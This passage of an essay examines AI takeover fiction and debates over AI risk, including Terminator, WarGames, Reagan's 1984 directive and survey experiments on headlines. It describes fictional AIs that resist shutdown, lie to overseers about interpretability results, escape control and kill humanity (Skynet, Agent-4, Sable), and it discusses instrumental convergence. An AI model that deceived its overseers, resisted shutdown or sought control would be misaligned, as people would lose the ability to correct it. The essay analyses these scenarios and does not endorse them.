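The difference seems to be one of emphasis in most of the stories and one of kind in a handful. Frelik's review of *Digital Rapture* (2012), an anthology of singularity fiction, supports this conclusion. He expected really strange futures and was surprised by how few of the stories conveyed one. He was sure only about "Nightfall", which became part of *Accelerando*. Butler's author and Lem's Golem had both said that a superior mind would be beyond human grasp, and Vinge and Stross built whole plots on the idea. Twelve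 famous works are a small, unrepresentative selection, but adding more old stories would probably strengthen the case for continuity, since Campbell's night of evolution would count as another fast example.

### Why films kept the war

The outcome in the last column depends more on the medium than on the date. Of the works that exist only in print, Butler's novel is the only one in which people clearly win. On film, people win in the *Terminator* series and *Transcendence* and reach a truce in the *Matrix* series, though they do neither in the film of *Colossus*.

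The computer scientist Amnon Eden thinks film has its own version of the singularity, which people confuse with the serious one. In *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016), he writes that careful accounts all expect superintelligence, accelerating change, and a break in history after which people can no longer foresee events. He calls the popular version a "meme", an old tale of hostile creations in which humanity fights an army of killer robots. Critics often attack the plots of films and believe they have refuted the hypothesis.

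Eden says that films show machines that hate people, while serious authors worry about machines that are indifferent to them. His example is that people keep pigs in cramped cages because they like bacon, not because they want to enslave pigs. But this describes the machines in *The Matrix* quite well, since they farm people for power. Eden himself points out that the physics is wrong, because a human body produces about as much electricity as a potato and costs far more to feed. Only Agent Smith, who tells Morpheus how much he hates the smell of human beings, clearly fits Eden's hostile type.

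His three features work better as a test. Skynet is hardly superintelligent if human soldiers can beat it on the ground. *Her* has all three features, and *Transcendence* has at least the first two. *Transcendence* also blurs another of Eden's distinctions, between a singularity of machines and one of enhanced human beings, because its machine is a copy of a man's mind. Cinema took up the singularity after Vinge's talk, but *Transcendence*, the more expensive of these two films, added a war and a human victory.

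Money is probably part of the reason. Hipple calls Hollywood "resolutely conservative" because studios pay for a production only when they are confident it will draw a large audience. By the 1990s the *Terminator* films had shown that audiences would pay to see people fight machines. *Her* cost a fraction of what *Transcendence* did, so it needed fewer viewers to be worth making.

Unlike film studios, novelists had a group of readers who demanded a plausible future. In a 2012 lecture that Hipple quotes, Vinge said that many science fiction readers thought the singularity very likely, and that a writer who claimed to be realistic and left it out was "in trouble with those readers". The same year, Stross said that the traditional audience likes stories where "things go faster", while his and Vinge's audience of computer enthusiasts likes stories where "things get smarter".

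Stross can describe a superhuman economy in numbers, but a director also needs images, and soldiers fighting robots are easy to film. Jonze avoided the need for an image of the machine by making Samantha a voice with no body. When she leaves, the camera stays with Theodore, who goes up to the roof with a friend and looks out over the city.

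## The case that takeover fiction misleads people about AI risk

Critics of takeover fiction mostly have the war films in mind. They make three objections, often without distinguishing them. Some think a takeover is unlikely and the stories make it seem likely. Others think the danger is real but comes from machines that are very good at pursuing the wrong goal, not from the malicious robots in the stories. Still others think the stories blame machines for what their owners do and draw attention away from harm AI already causes.

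### Do the stories exaggerate the danger?

In 2019, when *Terminator: Dark Fate* reached cinemas, several AI researchers complained about the series in BBC News' *Why Terminator*. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, the method behind most of today's AI, said the films did not match how people built AI then or would build it in the foreseeable future. He thought superintelligence was very far off, and that fundamental obstacles might keep machines from getting much beyond human intelligence. The best systems of the day could not even have controlled a mouse's body. Edward Grefenstette, a research scientist at Facebook, said an uncontrollable, all-powerful AI was "not going to happen", because progress came from developing very specific skills in controlled settings.

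These arguments depended on the state of the technology, which then changed. The leading AI systems are now general, so Grefenstette's reason no longer holds. Bengio changed his mind, and in 2023 he began to warn that advanced AI could drive humanity extinct. In *Podcast with Yoshua Bengio on why AI labs are playing dice*, he fears that somebody will build machines that are superior to people and pursue their own goals instead of people's. He calls this "playing dice with humanity's future" and thinks it should be a crime, like cloning human beings. Apart from the time travel, that isn't far from the story he had complained about. His change of mind doesn't prove that the danger is great, but he no longer accepts the premise of his complaint.

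Some people still argue that takeover fiction misleads the public about AI risk. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote that Anthropic and its rival OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years above 10 per cent. Steven Greenhut replied, in the R Street Institute's *Terminators aren't coming for us yet, so chill over AI* (2026), that after such news people who have watched many dystopian films can easily start thinking about building a bunker.

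Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technologies at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, makes a better argument in the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026). He calls forecasts of extinction by AI "prophecies" because each one depends on untestable assumptions about how events would lead to everybody's death. He and his colleagues had studied three possible routes to extinction: nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate. They could not rule extinction out, but concluded that even somebody trying to cause it would face significant constraints.

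Killing every human is certainly hard, which is a good reason to doubt precise forecasts of extinction. It is a weaker reason to doubt a takeover, since people can lose control of their future and survive, as they do under Asimov's Machines. Confident predictions that nothing will go wrong also rely on untestable assumptions.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a similar complaint in the title of their essay, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The "stories" are the arguments of people who worry about AI, not novels or films. The three have a business interest in the dispute because they work at Mechanize, a company that wants to automate human jobs, and they begin the essay by saying that critics accuse them of working to destroy the world.

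Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* gives a reason to expect real machines to behave differently from fictional ones. Animals evolved by competing to survive, which gave them an instinct for self-preservation that leads to an urge to dominate others. AI did not evolve that way, so it should have neither. The usual reply is that a machine can have a reason to survive without an instinct for it. Whatever its goal, it will probably fail if somebody switches it off, and it will usually do better with more resources. Researchers call this "instrumental convergence", because very different goals lead to the same intermediate steps. The prediction applies only to machines that plan well and pursue a goal persistently.

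A University of Surrey academic argues in *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god*, published by Live Science, that AI also depends on electricity, cooling, specialised chips and technicians. In most scenarios people could stop a hostile machine by withdrawing any of these, and a truly intelligent machine would know that destroying its support system would be self-defeating. That makes a sudden war of extermination less likely while machines still need people. But Butler's machines needed people too, and he expected them to feed the people who tended them well and keep them in service.

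Several recent critics no longer blame Hollywood for the fear. Ball writes in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry has imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity. Researchers in the laboratories disowned that story in 2019, but by 2026 some of their successors were the best-known people telling it. Franzen (2026) writes in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that he is more afraid of people who use AI to oppress and kill others, but he names Coxon, Hubinger and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among those who have raised the alarm.

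If the people who build AI systems are worried, films cannot be the only reason the public is worried too. But fiction may also have influenced the builders. Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022) note in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* that AI and robotics researchers generally know the genre well.

Even a modest probability may deserve attention. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. A film that made this outcome look certain would mislead its audience, but so would a commentator who told them to forget about it. *Big bang, low bar* argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely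 ignore it. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) add that it is not much comfort if dangerous machines are far off, because safety methods may take longer to develop than the machines.

### Do they show the wrong danger?

The physicist Stephen Hawking took the danger seriously but objected to the usual picture of it. In a 2015 Reddit question session, he told a teacher that the real risk with AI "isn't malice but competence", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. He gave the example of someone in charge of a hydroelectric project, who does not hate ants but will drown them if there is an anthill in the area to be flooded. A superintelligent machine would be extremely good at reaching its goals, and people could be in the ants' position if those goals did not match theirs.

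*The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, describes three mistakes behind the typical news story about killer robots. The first is to think that a machine must be conscious to be dangerous. A driverless car can hit a pedestrian and a heat-seeking missile can pursue its target without feeling anything. The second is to think that a dangerous machine must hate people. The third is to think that it must be a robot, when a superhuman intelligence with an internet connection could manipulate markets or pay people to act for it.

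Emilia Javorsky, who directs the institute's work on imagining better futures, says in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that in the early days every article about the institute's work on AI risk "had a Terminator in it".

In January 2015 about 70 researchers met in Puerto Rico, and the Future of Life Institute published an open letter on making AI reliable and beneficial. The letter mentioned "potential pitfalls" but was otherwise optimistic. According to Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), CNET and the BBC turned it into alarming headlines without interviewing anyone who had written it. Viktoriya Krakovna, one of the institute's founders, was dismayed that reporters wrote almost only about superintelligence. Then Elon Musk gave the institute ten million dollars for safety research and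 talked about outcomes from which civilisation might not recover. Popular Science added a note admitting that it had underplayed the institute's interest in superintelligence, so the concern was real even though the headlines had exaggerated the letter.

Eden thinks that the many articles illustrated with Arnold Schwarzenegger's cyborg face have confused the debate for people who want to discuss AI risk seriously. He reports that an American think tank called Musk and Hawking "fear-mongering luddites", as if they had warned about killer robots.

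A writer who posts as skluug on an online forum about effective charity has given the best answer to Hawking's side. Skluug points out that Skynet does not hate anyone. In both of the first two films it attacks people to protect itself, which is a simple form of instrumental convergence. Skluug argues that advocates confuse the public when they say the real risk is nothing like *Terminator* and then describe machines that kill everybody as a means to an end. Skluug thinks they deny the resemblance mainly because they are afraid of sounding silly. Skluug grants that the films leave out superhuman cleverness, and suggests "worse than Terminator" as a better short description of the risk.

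The older stories support skluug. Williamson's humanoids want to protect people, Colossus wants to prevent war, and both do harm because they are so good at their jobs. Ellison's AM does hate people, but it is an exception among the famous machines. Not all fictional AIs have humanoid bodies, either. Osawa and colleagues chose 115 fictional AI systems with help from seven experts from a Japanese association of science fiction writers, scored each on nine characteristics, and sorted them by computer into four types: human-like characters, intelligent machines, helpers such as vehicles, and infrastructure. Because the sample was meant to be varied, it shows what the genre contains, not what most people remember. The complaint about malice and metal soldiers applies better to news pictures and a few blockbusters than to science fiction as a whole.

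In *Existential Risks* (2002), Nick Bostrom supposes that people judge which futures are realistic partly by what they have seen on screen and read in novels. If so, they will overestimate the probability of scenarios that make good stories, because those feel familiar. He calls this "good-story bias". He suggests that films rarely show humanity suddenly going extinct, without warning and without a successor, because it would be dull to watch, though it may be much more probable than a war in which heroes defeat robot warriors.

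Bostrom thought that correcting for this bias should shift belief from dramatic disasters to boring ones, and possibly raise the estimate of the total risk. People often cite the bias as a reason to worry less about AI, which is almost the opposite of his conclusion. He put the chance of an existential disaster at 25 per cent or more. The bias should also affect how people expect a takeover to end, because films so often let the humans win. But he offered all this as a supposition, and admitted that the evidence on how people misjudge risks was ambiguous.

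Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a broader objection, which he calls "the logical fallacy of generalizing from fictional evidence". He says that when he tries to introduce people to advanced AI, more than half the time they respond by mentioning *Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. They don't believe the films, but they ask whether AI would lead to nuclear war as it does in *Terminator*, as if the film were a historical case from another planet.

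He gives two reasons why even a careful writer's story is a poor guide. The first is that a forecaster can give several outcomes, each with a probability, while a novelist has to choose one and fill in the details. Every added detail makes the story less likely to come true.

The second concerns how much evidence it takes to single out one scenario. Each bit of evidence halves the number of remaining possibilities. Picking one scenario out of 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely ones takes 100 bits, and after the first 98 only four scenarios are left. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed to find the few possibilities worth discussing. Someone who starts by asking whether machines will keep people in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, has skipped that step and let a scriptwriter choose the scenario. Yudkowsky once caught himself making this mistake. In an argument about how much brain-computer links would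 increase intelligence, he defended a character from Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime* by saying that the man had lost most of his hardware, then remembered that the character was fictional.

An angry user of the social network X made the same mistake in September 2026, after Donald Trump had called fears about AI a hoax. The post, which Golding quotes in *La apuesta de Trump por la IA inquieta a estadounidenses*, says that whatever a person can imagine will happen sooner or later, and that *Terminator* is now a documentary. Dismissing a danger as "just science fiction" is also an argument from fictional evidence, because a danger does not become impossible when a film shows it. Yudkowsky's objection is to using stories as proof. A story can still illustrate a mechanism that somebody has argued for independently, although he thinks vivid examples tend to crowd out other possibilities.

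### Do they hide the owners?

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang thinks the frightening machine already exists and is a company. His *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017) begins with Elon Musk's example of an AI that has the job of picking strawberries and destroys civilisation to cover the earth with strawberry fields. Chiang writes that this AI does what every technology start-up wishes it could do, growing exponentially and destroying its competitors until it has a monopoly (reprinted in New Savanna's *Ted Chiang on ethical blindness, capitalism and the rogue impulses*, 2022).

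He had wondered why anyone would expect a machine to solve problems that no human could, yet be unable to step back and ask whether its plan was a good idea. His answer was that companies lack this kind of insight. The people in charge have it, but the market does not reward them for using it. He concluded that billionaires imagine a ruthless superintelligence because they are ruthless themselves, and that the concentration of power in Google, Facebook and Amazon was a much greater concern. He wanted companies "to behave better than the AIs they fear", though he did not ask them to abandon capitalism.

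In the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, Chiang later says more generally that most fears about technology are best understood as fears about how capitalism will use it. His 2023 essay, discussed in Schneier on Security's *Ted Chiang on the Risks of AI* (2023), compares AI to McKinsey, a consulting firm that managers can blame for unpopular decisions such as lay-offs. Managers can blame software in a similar way.

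The psychiatrist Scott Alexander answered Chiang's 2017 essay in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018). He agreed that companies and superintelligent machines might behave alike, since both could pursue one goal and ignore everything else that people value. But he argued that this resemblance is no reason to think superintelligent machines will never exist, just as the resemblance between fusion power plants and stars is no reason to think fusion power is impossible. He also distrusted Chiang's psychological explanation, because a clever critic can dismiss any warning as a projection of the warner's own faults. He added that the billionaires took up the theory only after Bostrom and Yudkowsky had worked it out.

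The history of the stories supports Alexander here. Butler wrote about machines taking over in 1863, when his experience of business was sheep farming in New Zealand. Alexander mostly didn't address Chiang's one direct argument, that superintelligence is so vaguely defined that people could as easily imagine a benevolent genie or a mathematician lost in abstract proofs. A commenter on Alexander's post replied that if a superintelligence could take any of a billion forms, there is little reason to assume that most of them would be safe to live with. Another said that Chiang had actually shown that capitalism is dangerous for the reasons people give for fearing AI, which doesn't make AI any less dangerous. Charles Stross was more restrained in comparing companies to AI. In his Leipzig speech, he called companies "slow AI" and looked at their history for hints of how faster machines might behave.

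Some scholars see owners as already present in robot stories. The word "robot" comes from the Czech *robota*, the forced labour that serfs owed their lords. Kevin LaGrandeur traces the "artificial slave" through much older tales of manufactured servants who become too powerful for their masters, and Gregory Jerome Hampton reads American robot stories as a continuation of the country's thinking about slavery. Osawa and colleagues place the golem of Jewish folklore in this tradition, as a manufactured servant that breaks free of human control.

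*R.U.R.* supports this reading well. Helena Glory resembles an abolitionist, and Domin's plan to divide the robots by colour and language is an old way of controlling workers. When Radius appeals to history, he means that the robots learned to kill and rule from their masters. The uprising is frightening from the masters' point of view, but an audience that shares the robots' point of view may see it as justified.

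The charge that takeover fiction hides the machines' owners fails against Čapek, who put the managers on stage and had them discuss the price of a robot. It is stronger against the first *Terminator* film, where the machine has no grievance and the people who built it are barely mentioned. But if we read robots as enslaved people, they stand for human beings, and we can't learn from a story about oppressed people whether a machine that nobody has wronged would turn on its makers.

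### Do warnings about extinction crowd out present harms?

Chiang's followers and many others also claim that talk of a takeover takes attention that people should give to harm happening now. In 2019 Joanna Bryson, an AI ethics researcher, told the BBC that AI was already helping people destroy their democracies. The article's examples included face recognition used against the Uighurs in China. In 2023 the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. Some specialists interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* also suspected that tales of superintelligence distract the public. One said that such scenarios make vivid thought experiments and are easy to talk about, but that this does not mean the greatest risk lies there.

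Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and divided participants into four groups. One group saw five news headlines, each with its opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second saw five about immediate problems such as bias and misinformation, a third saw five about benefits, and the control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

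Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how great the impact would be. The figures below are the changes Hoes and Gilardi found in the ratings of people who read the headlines about existential threats.

| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.28 | not reported | +0.25 |
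| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not reported | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not reported | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not reported | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

"Not significant" means that the result could easily be chance after correcting for the 69 hypotheses tested. The headlines made people think AI was more capable of catastrophe. If they had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. Only the impact rating in the second study fell, and it did not fall again in the larger third study. In every group of the third study, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and rated immediate harm as more likely.

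This is good evidence that a few frightening headlines do not make people forget about bias or lost jobs. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* takes it as a sign that worries about AI generally add to one another, and objects to Hoes calling extinction "sci-fi doom" when announcing the result. Gilardi said in a University of Zurich press release that public debate should not be "either-or".

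However, the experiments did not use fiction, and reading five headlines once is very different from growing up with the *Terminator* films. A person can also rate two dangers highly without choosing between them, while newspapers have limited front-page space and parliaments have limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the result as evidence against a simple theory of distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether talk of existential risk affects funding, regulation and the choice of experts.

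Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that campaign messages about extinction have not produced lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to grasp. Concern rises more when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health. If that is right, stories of doom draw less public attention than their critics fear.

### Which of these criticisms can be true together

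Takeover fiction can be criticized for exaggerating the danger of AI and for distracting people from its realistic form. Whether both criticisms can be true depends on what "the danger" means. A critic who thinks any loss of control to machines is too remote to worry about cannot also complain that films distract people from the realistic version of it. But if the danger is a war against robot soldiers, both can be true, because good-story bias would make people overestimate the chance of that war and underestimate the chance of a quieter takeover.

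The milder form of the criticism about owners fits with either view. A company racing its rivals might cut its safety work and build the indifferent machine that Hawking described, and Vinge's argument that competition favours dangerous machines is close to Chiang's complaint about the market. The stronger form treats the runaway machine as only a metaphor for the company, which contradicts Hawking because it leaves no actual machine to fear.

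The critics also expect different effects on the audience. If the films exaggerate the danger, we would expect viewers to be too frightened of AI. If the films show the wrong danger, we would expect some of the same viewers to be too calm, because they see no robot soldiers and conclude that they are safe.

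## The case that takeover fiction is a useful warning

Handing the world's missiles or its economy to a machine may be a mistake that nobody would be in a position to learn from. Fiction lets people think through such a mistake before anyone makes it. Readers of Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" could see in 1947 that making a machine tamper-proof also prevents people from correcting it, without an engineer having to build one first.

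A story can be a useful warning even if its events are unlikely and never happen. It only has to describe one way things could go wrong, clearly enough that somebody checks for it. If the purpose is to warn, the complaint that films get the details wrong matters less, because a writer who wants to prevent a disaster hopes it won't happen as described.

### Prophecies that prevent themselves

The American science fiction writer David Brin uses the term "self-preventing prophecy" for a work that helps prevent the future it depicts. In *George Orwell and the Self-Preventing Prophecy*, an essay he first wrote for a conference in 1999, he argued that *Nineteen Eighty-Four* frightened millions of people into resisting Big Brother, and so may have helped keep Orwell's future from happening. He made similar claims for films about accidental nuclear war, such as *Dr. Strangelove* and *Fail-Safe*,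 and even for Marx's *Das Kapital*. In *Our Favorite Cliché*, he compares these works to a stick that people can use to poke the ground ahead as they charge into a murky future.

A successful warning is hard to tell from a false alarm, because in both cases the disaster never comes and the author looks like an alarmist. The tyranny Orwell described may have failed to arrive in the West because people read his novel, because of something else, or because it was never on its way. Brin concedes that nobody can prove such works made a difference, but insists that they drew the attention of large numbers of people. Attention can also have the wrong effect. A commenter on his blog worried that some readers treat *Nineteen Eighty-Four* as an instruction manual.

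The argument needs a case where someone recorded how a story affected a decision. Brin (2016), in *sci fi warnings and optimism calling*, offers the film *WarGames* as an example. He also proposes a volunteer group of well-read fans, called "There's A Story About That", whom officials could consult when something strange happens.

### Reagan and *WarGames*

In *WarGames* (1983), the American military has put a computer in charge of launching its nuclear missiles because too many officers refused to turn their keys in a test. A teenager looking for unreleased computer games has his own computer dial phone numbers until other computers answer. One of them belongs to NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America. He starts what he takes for a game of nuclear war, and the military's computer nearly launches the real missiles.

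The screenwriters, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, were not sure this could happen, since the military presumably kept its computers off the public telephone lines. Lasker lived near the RAND Corporation, which put them in touch with Willis Ware, an engineer who had helped to design software for the real NORAD computer. Kaplan (2016), in *'WarGames' and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, recounts that Ware told them it could, because some officers left a way in so that they could work from home at weekends. Ware had published a paper in 1967 about the risks of giving many people remote access to a computer, and hardly anyone in government had acted on it.

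Lasker also got the film to the president. The Reagans had been regular guests at his parents' dinner parties when he was a child, and he says in MEL Magazine's *How the Movie 'WarGames' Inspired Ronald Reagan's Cybersecurity Policies* that he arranged the screening by calling Nancy Reagan's office. The film opened on 3 June 1983, and the Reagan Library's list of films the president watched includes a screening at Camp David the next day. According to Mark Weinberg, a press officer who was there, Nancy Reagan broke the silence at the end by asking whether it could really happen. The president's doctor said that it could and that he had done it himself, referring to the scene in which the boy uses a ring-pull to make a free telephone call.

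The following Wednesday, 8 June, Reagan met his national security advisers and sixteen members of Congress to discuss arms talks with the Soviet Union. He put down his notes and described the plot at length, while some of the lawmakers tried not to smile. Then he asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later, Vessey told him the problem was much worse than he thought.

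The answer came from Donald Latham, a Pentagon official who had worked for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Latham knew the NSA had long been breaking into Soviet and Chinese systems and assumed others could do the same to the United States. He was also an old friend of Ware's.

Fifteen months after the question, on 17 September 1984, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145. The White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984) begins by warning that communications and computer systems are "highly susceptible to interception, unauthorized electronic access" and similar attacks. It lists foreign nations, terrorists and criminals as possible attackers, and notes that pieces of unclassified information can reveal secrets when combined. The directive set up a steering group under the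 president's national security adviser, and an interagency committee below it to write detailed policies. The secretary of defense became responsible for carrying out those policies. The director of the NSA became "national manager", with authority to examine government systems for weaknesses and set security standards. The government would also encourage private companies to protect their systems. The work was to start with computers connected to communications networks, the kind of connection the boy in the film uses to get in.

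### What the film did and did not cause

The film was not the only reason for the directive. A draft, *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), survives in the CIA's files with a covering note dated 7 September that year. The official who wrote the note explained that Ken de Graffenreid, of the National Security Council staff, had gathered a small group to rewrite the Carter administration's 1977 policy on protecting telecommunications. The group had first met on 29 August and was working from an NSA draft. The note doesn't mention films or the president's question. The official was concerned that adding computers changed the policy's scope and that the NSA's new role was controversial.

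Reagan's question came less than three months before that meeting, so it could have prompted the whole exercise, as Kaplan believes. It could also have had a smaller effect, such as leading officials to add computers to a revision they already planned. The NSA had its own reasons to want the wider policy. The film clearly brought Ware's concern, which officials had neglected for sixteen years, to a president who could demand an answer.

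People also credit *WarGames* with the first federal laws against hacking, which Congress passed in 1984 and extended in 1986. Kevin Bankston, a technology policy lawyer, told MEL Magazine that members of Congress watched clips from the film in committee hearings. But the hearing recorded in the House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Computer Systems Protection Act* (1984) took place in September 1982, more than eight months before the film opened. Congress also had a real case to consider, the "414s", computer enthusiasts from Milwaukee. *Attacks on computers*, a Los Alamos laboratory summary, lists several days of hearings in 1983 on them and others like them, as well as six House bills on computer crime.

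The film may also have skewed the debate towards outside hackers. Dishonest employees with authorised access were a far greater risk to computers in the 1980s, but they made a less dramatic story than a teenager who could start a war.

Congress then reversed part of the directive. Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat concerned with civil liberties, objected to giving a military intelligence agency power over civilian computers, and Congress passed the Computer Security Act of 1987 under his leadership. The law made a civilian body, now called the National Institute of Standards and Technology, responsible for the security of unclassified, non-military government systems, and limited the NSA there to technical help (EPIC, *Computer Security Act of 1987*). The dispute was mostly about who should be in charge. Two years earlier, Congress's own auditors had called the directive a positive step that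 broadly matched a House subcommittee's recommendations (GAO, *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies*, 1985).

*WarGames* is more about hacking and nuclear command than machine takeover. Its computer doesn't want to rule anybody, and it gives up the war once it works out that nobody can win. But Lasker, one of the writers, summed up their message as "don't get humans out of the loop". He recalled that James Hartinger, the general in charge of NORAD, loved the message and told him the Pentagon kept trying to make him speed things up by taking people out.

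There is much less evidence that this message influenced policy. David Scott Lewis, a hacker on whom the screenwriters partly modelled their hero, believes that after the film both superpowers disconnected their systems and put more people in the loop, but he offers no evidence. The declassified text of the directive has no rule about launching missiles. Weinberg, the press officer, flatly denies that films changed Reagan's mind about nuclear weapons. The government acted on the part of the plot that its experts could confirm, that a hacker could get in over a telephone line.

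David Kirby, who studies how scientists work with film-makers, calls this pattern "The WarGames Effect". He found that many scientists advise on films because they hope to scare the public into supporting a cause. Advisers on *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, two 1998 films about objects from space heading for the earth, wanted to reduce what he calls the "giggle factor" around that danger. Public hearings on the subject followed.

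These successes depended on specialists who already understood the danger, as well as on fear. In each case the film got people to listen to them. In 1983 Latham could answer within a week because his old agency was breaking into other people's computers, as the boy does in the film. An official who asked whether people could control a machine far cleverer than themselves would get a range of opinions, and no specialist could settle the matter from experience.

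### Hawking and *Transcendence*

By 2014, ridicule was a problem for people who worried about AI. Stephen Hawking, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek responded to it in *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, an article in The Independent. The film *Transcendence*, about a dying researcher whose mind goes into a computer, had just opened. The four wrote that it was tempting to dismiss highly intelligent machines as mere science fiction, but that doing so would be "potentially our worst mistake in history".

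They used the film only as a starting point, and argued that no physical law prevents particles from being arranged into a better computer than the human brain. They cited Good's idea of machines that repeatedly improve their own design, and added that events might unfold differently than in the film. They wrote that the short-term effect of AI depends on who controls it, and the long-term effect on whether anyone can control it.

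They also told a small science fiction story of their own, in which a superior alien civilisation sends a message saying it will arrive in a few decades. People would not just reply that they would leave the lights on, yet the four thought the world was doing more or less that about AI, because little serious research was going on outside a few non-profit institutes. They had a stake in this complaint, since Hawking, Russell and Tegmark were advisers to one of the institutes they named, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge (Moss, 2014).

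In 1983 the film WarGames led President Reagan to take the danger of computer break-ins seriously. In 2014, when Transcendence was released, four scientists argued that people shouldn't dismiss the danger of highly intelligent machines as science fiction. Defenders of takeover fiction have to accept that it can make a warning sound sillier as well as draw attention to it.

### Takeover stories by people who expect a takeover

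People who warn about AI have since begun to write takeover stories themselves. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month account of the near future. Alexander is the psychiatrist who answered Ted Chiang's essay about companies.

*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems do more and more of its research. By the middle of 2027 they have made that research ten times as fast. The company then builds Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. OpenBrain's researchers discover that Agent-4 has been lying about interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside such systems, probably because the results would expose it. The news leaks and causes an outcry. OpenBrain has to choose between going back to a less capable system and carrying on. China is only a few months behind, and the people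 making the choice stand to lose power if they slow down.

The story has two endings. In one, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down. In the other it races on, and the American and Chinese AIs merge into a single system, supposedly to prevent a war. In the New England Skeptical Society's summary (The NESS, 2026), the merged AI then largely runs the world's governments, medicine advances and most people are prosperous. Later, the AI decides that people are holding back its pursuit of knowledge and kills them all with a biological agent.

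Yudkowsky and Soares tell a similar story in the middle of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their fictional AI, Sable, begins to plot against its makers while working overnight on math problems. It escapes, earns money, finds human helpers and spreads a virus that causes cancer. The survivors need Sable to design treatments and do the jobs of those who died, so they give it more computers and robots. Once it no longer needs people, the survivors die too.

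Readers of the older fiction will recognise a good deal of this:

| Story | How fast | Motive | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| *R.U.R.* | Revolt ten years after the play opens, then weeks or months of killing | To be masters | Robots kill all but one man |
| *Colossus* | Days, perhaps weeks | To prevent war | The merged computers rule |
| *The Terminator* and its 1991 sequel | 25 days | To survive | People win after some thirty years |
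| *AI 2027*, race ending | About a year to superintelligence, extinction around 2030 | Knowledge, with people in the way | Extinction |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Stopped in time | The same | OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | One night to start plotting, much longer to finish | Aims that nobody intended | Extinction |

The merger of two rival powers' machines also happens in *Colossus*, though it may not have been borrowed from there. OpenBrain's managers are in much the same position as Čapek's, whose shareholders and customers would not let them stop. The prosperous years resemble life under Asimov's Machines. The chief difference is that Agent-4 and Sable act helpful until it is too late to resist, whereas Colossus announces its terms and the humanoids explain themselves to anyone who asks. People therefore can't tell when they lost control, and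 neither extinction story has a war they might win. Bostrom suspected that films avoid such endings because they are dull to watch.

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* as a story partly because they found claims about the future often frustratingly vague. They say they aimed for predictive accuracy, starting from the present and repeatedly asking "what would happen next" without working toward a particular ending. A concrete story also gives critics something to attack, and they offered thousands of dollars in prizes to encourage that. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) drops the earlier premise that one company dominates, because by early 2026 several were competing for the lead. It gives the fictional company OpenBrain two rivals only a month behind.

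The drawback of a concrete story is that it feels likelier than it is. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening once the one before it has happened, the whole sequence has a chance of about 11 per cent. Few readers who have seen each step follow sensibly from the last will guess a figure that low. Yudkowsky made the general point himself when he warned against generalising from fiction. He and Soares answer that the route in their story is guesswork, and that only the destination is easy to predict. This is consistent, since many routes could lead to the same place and their chances add up. But the reader has seen only one route in detail, and cannot tell from the story how many others there are or how likely each one is.

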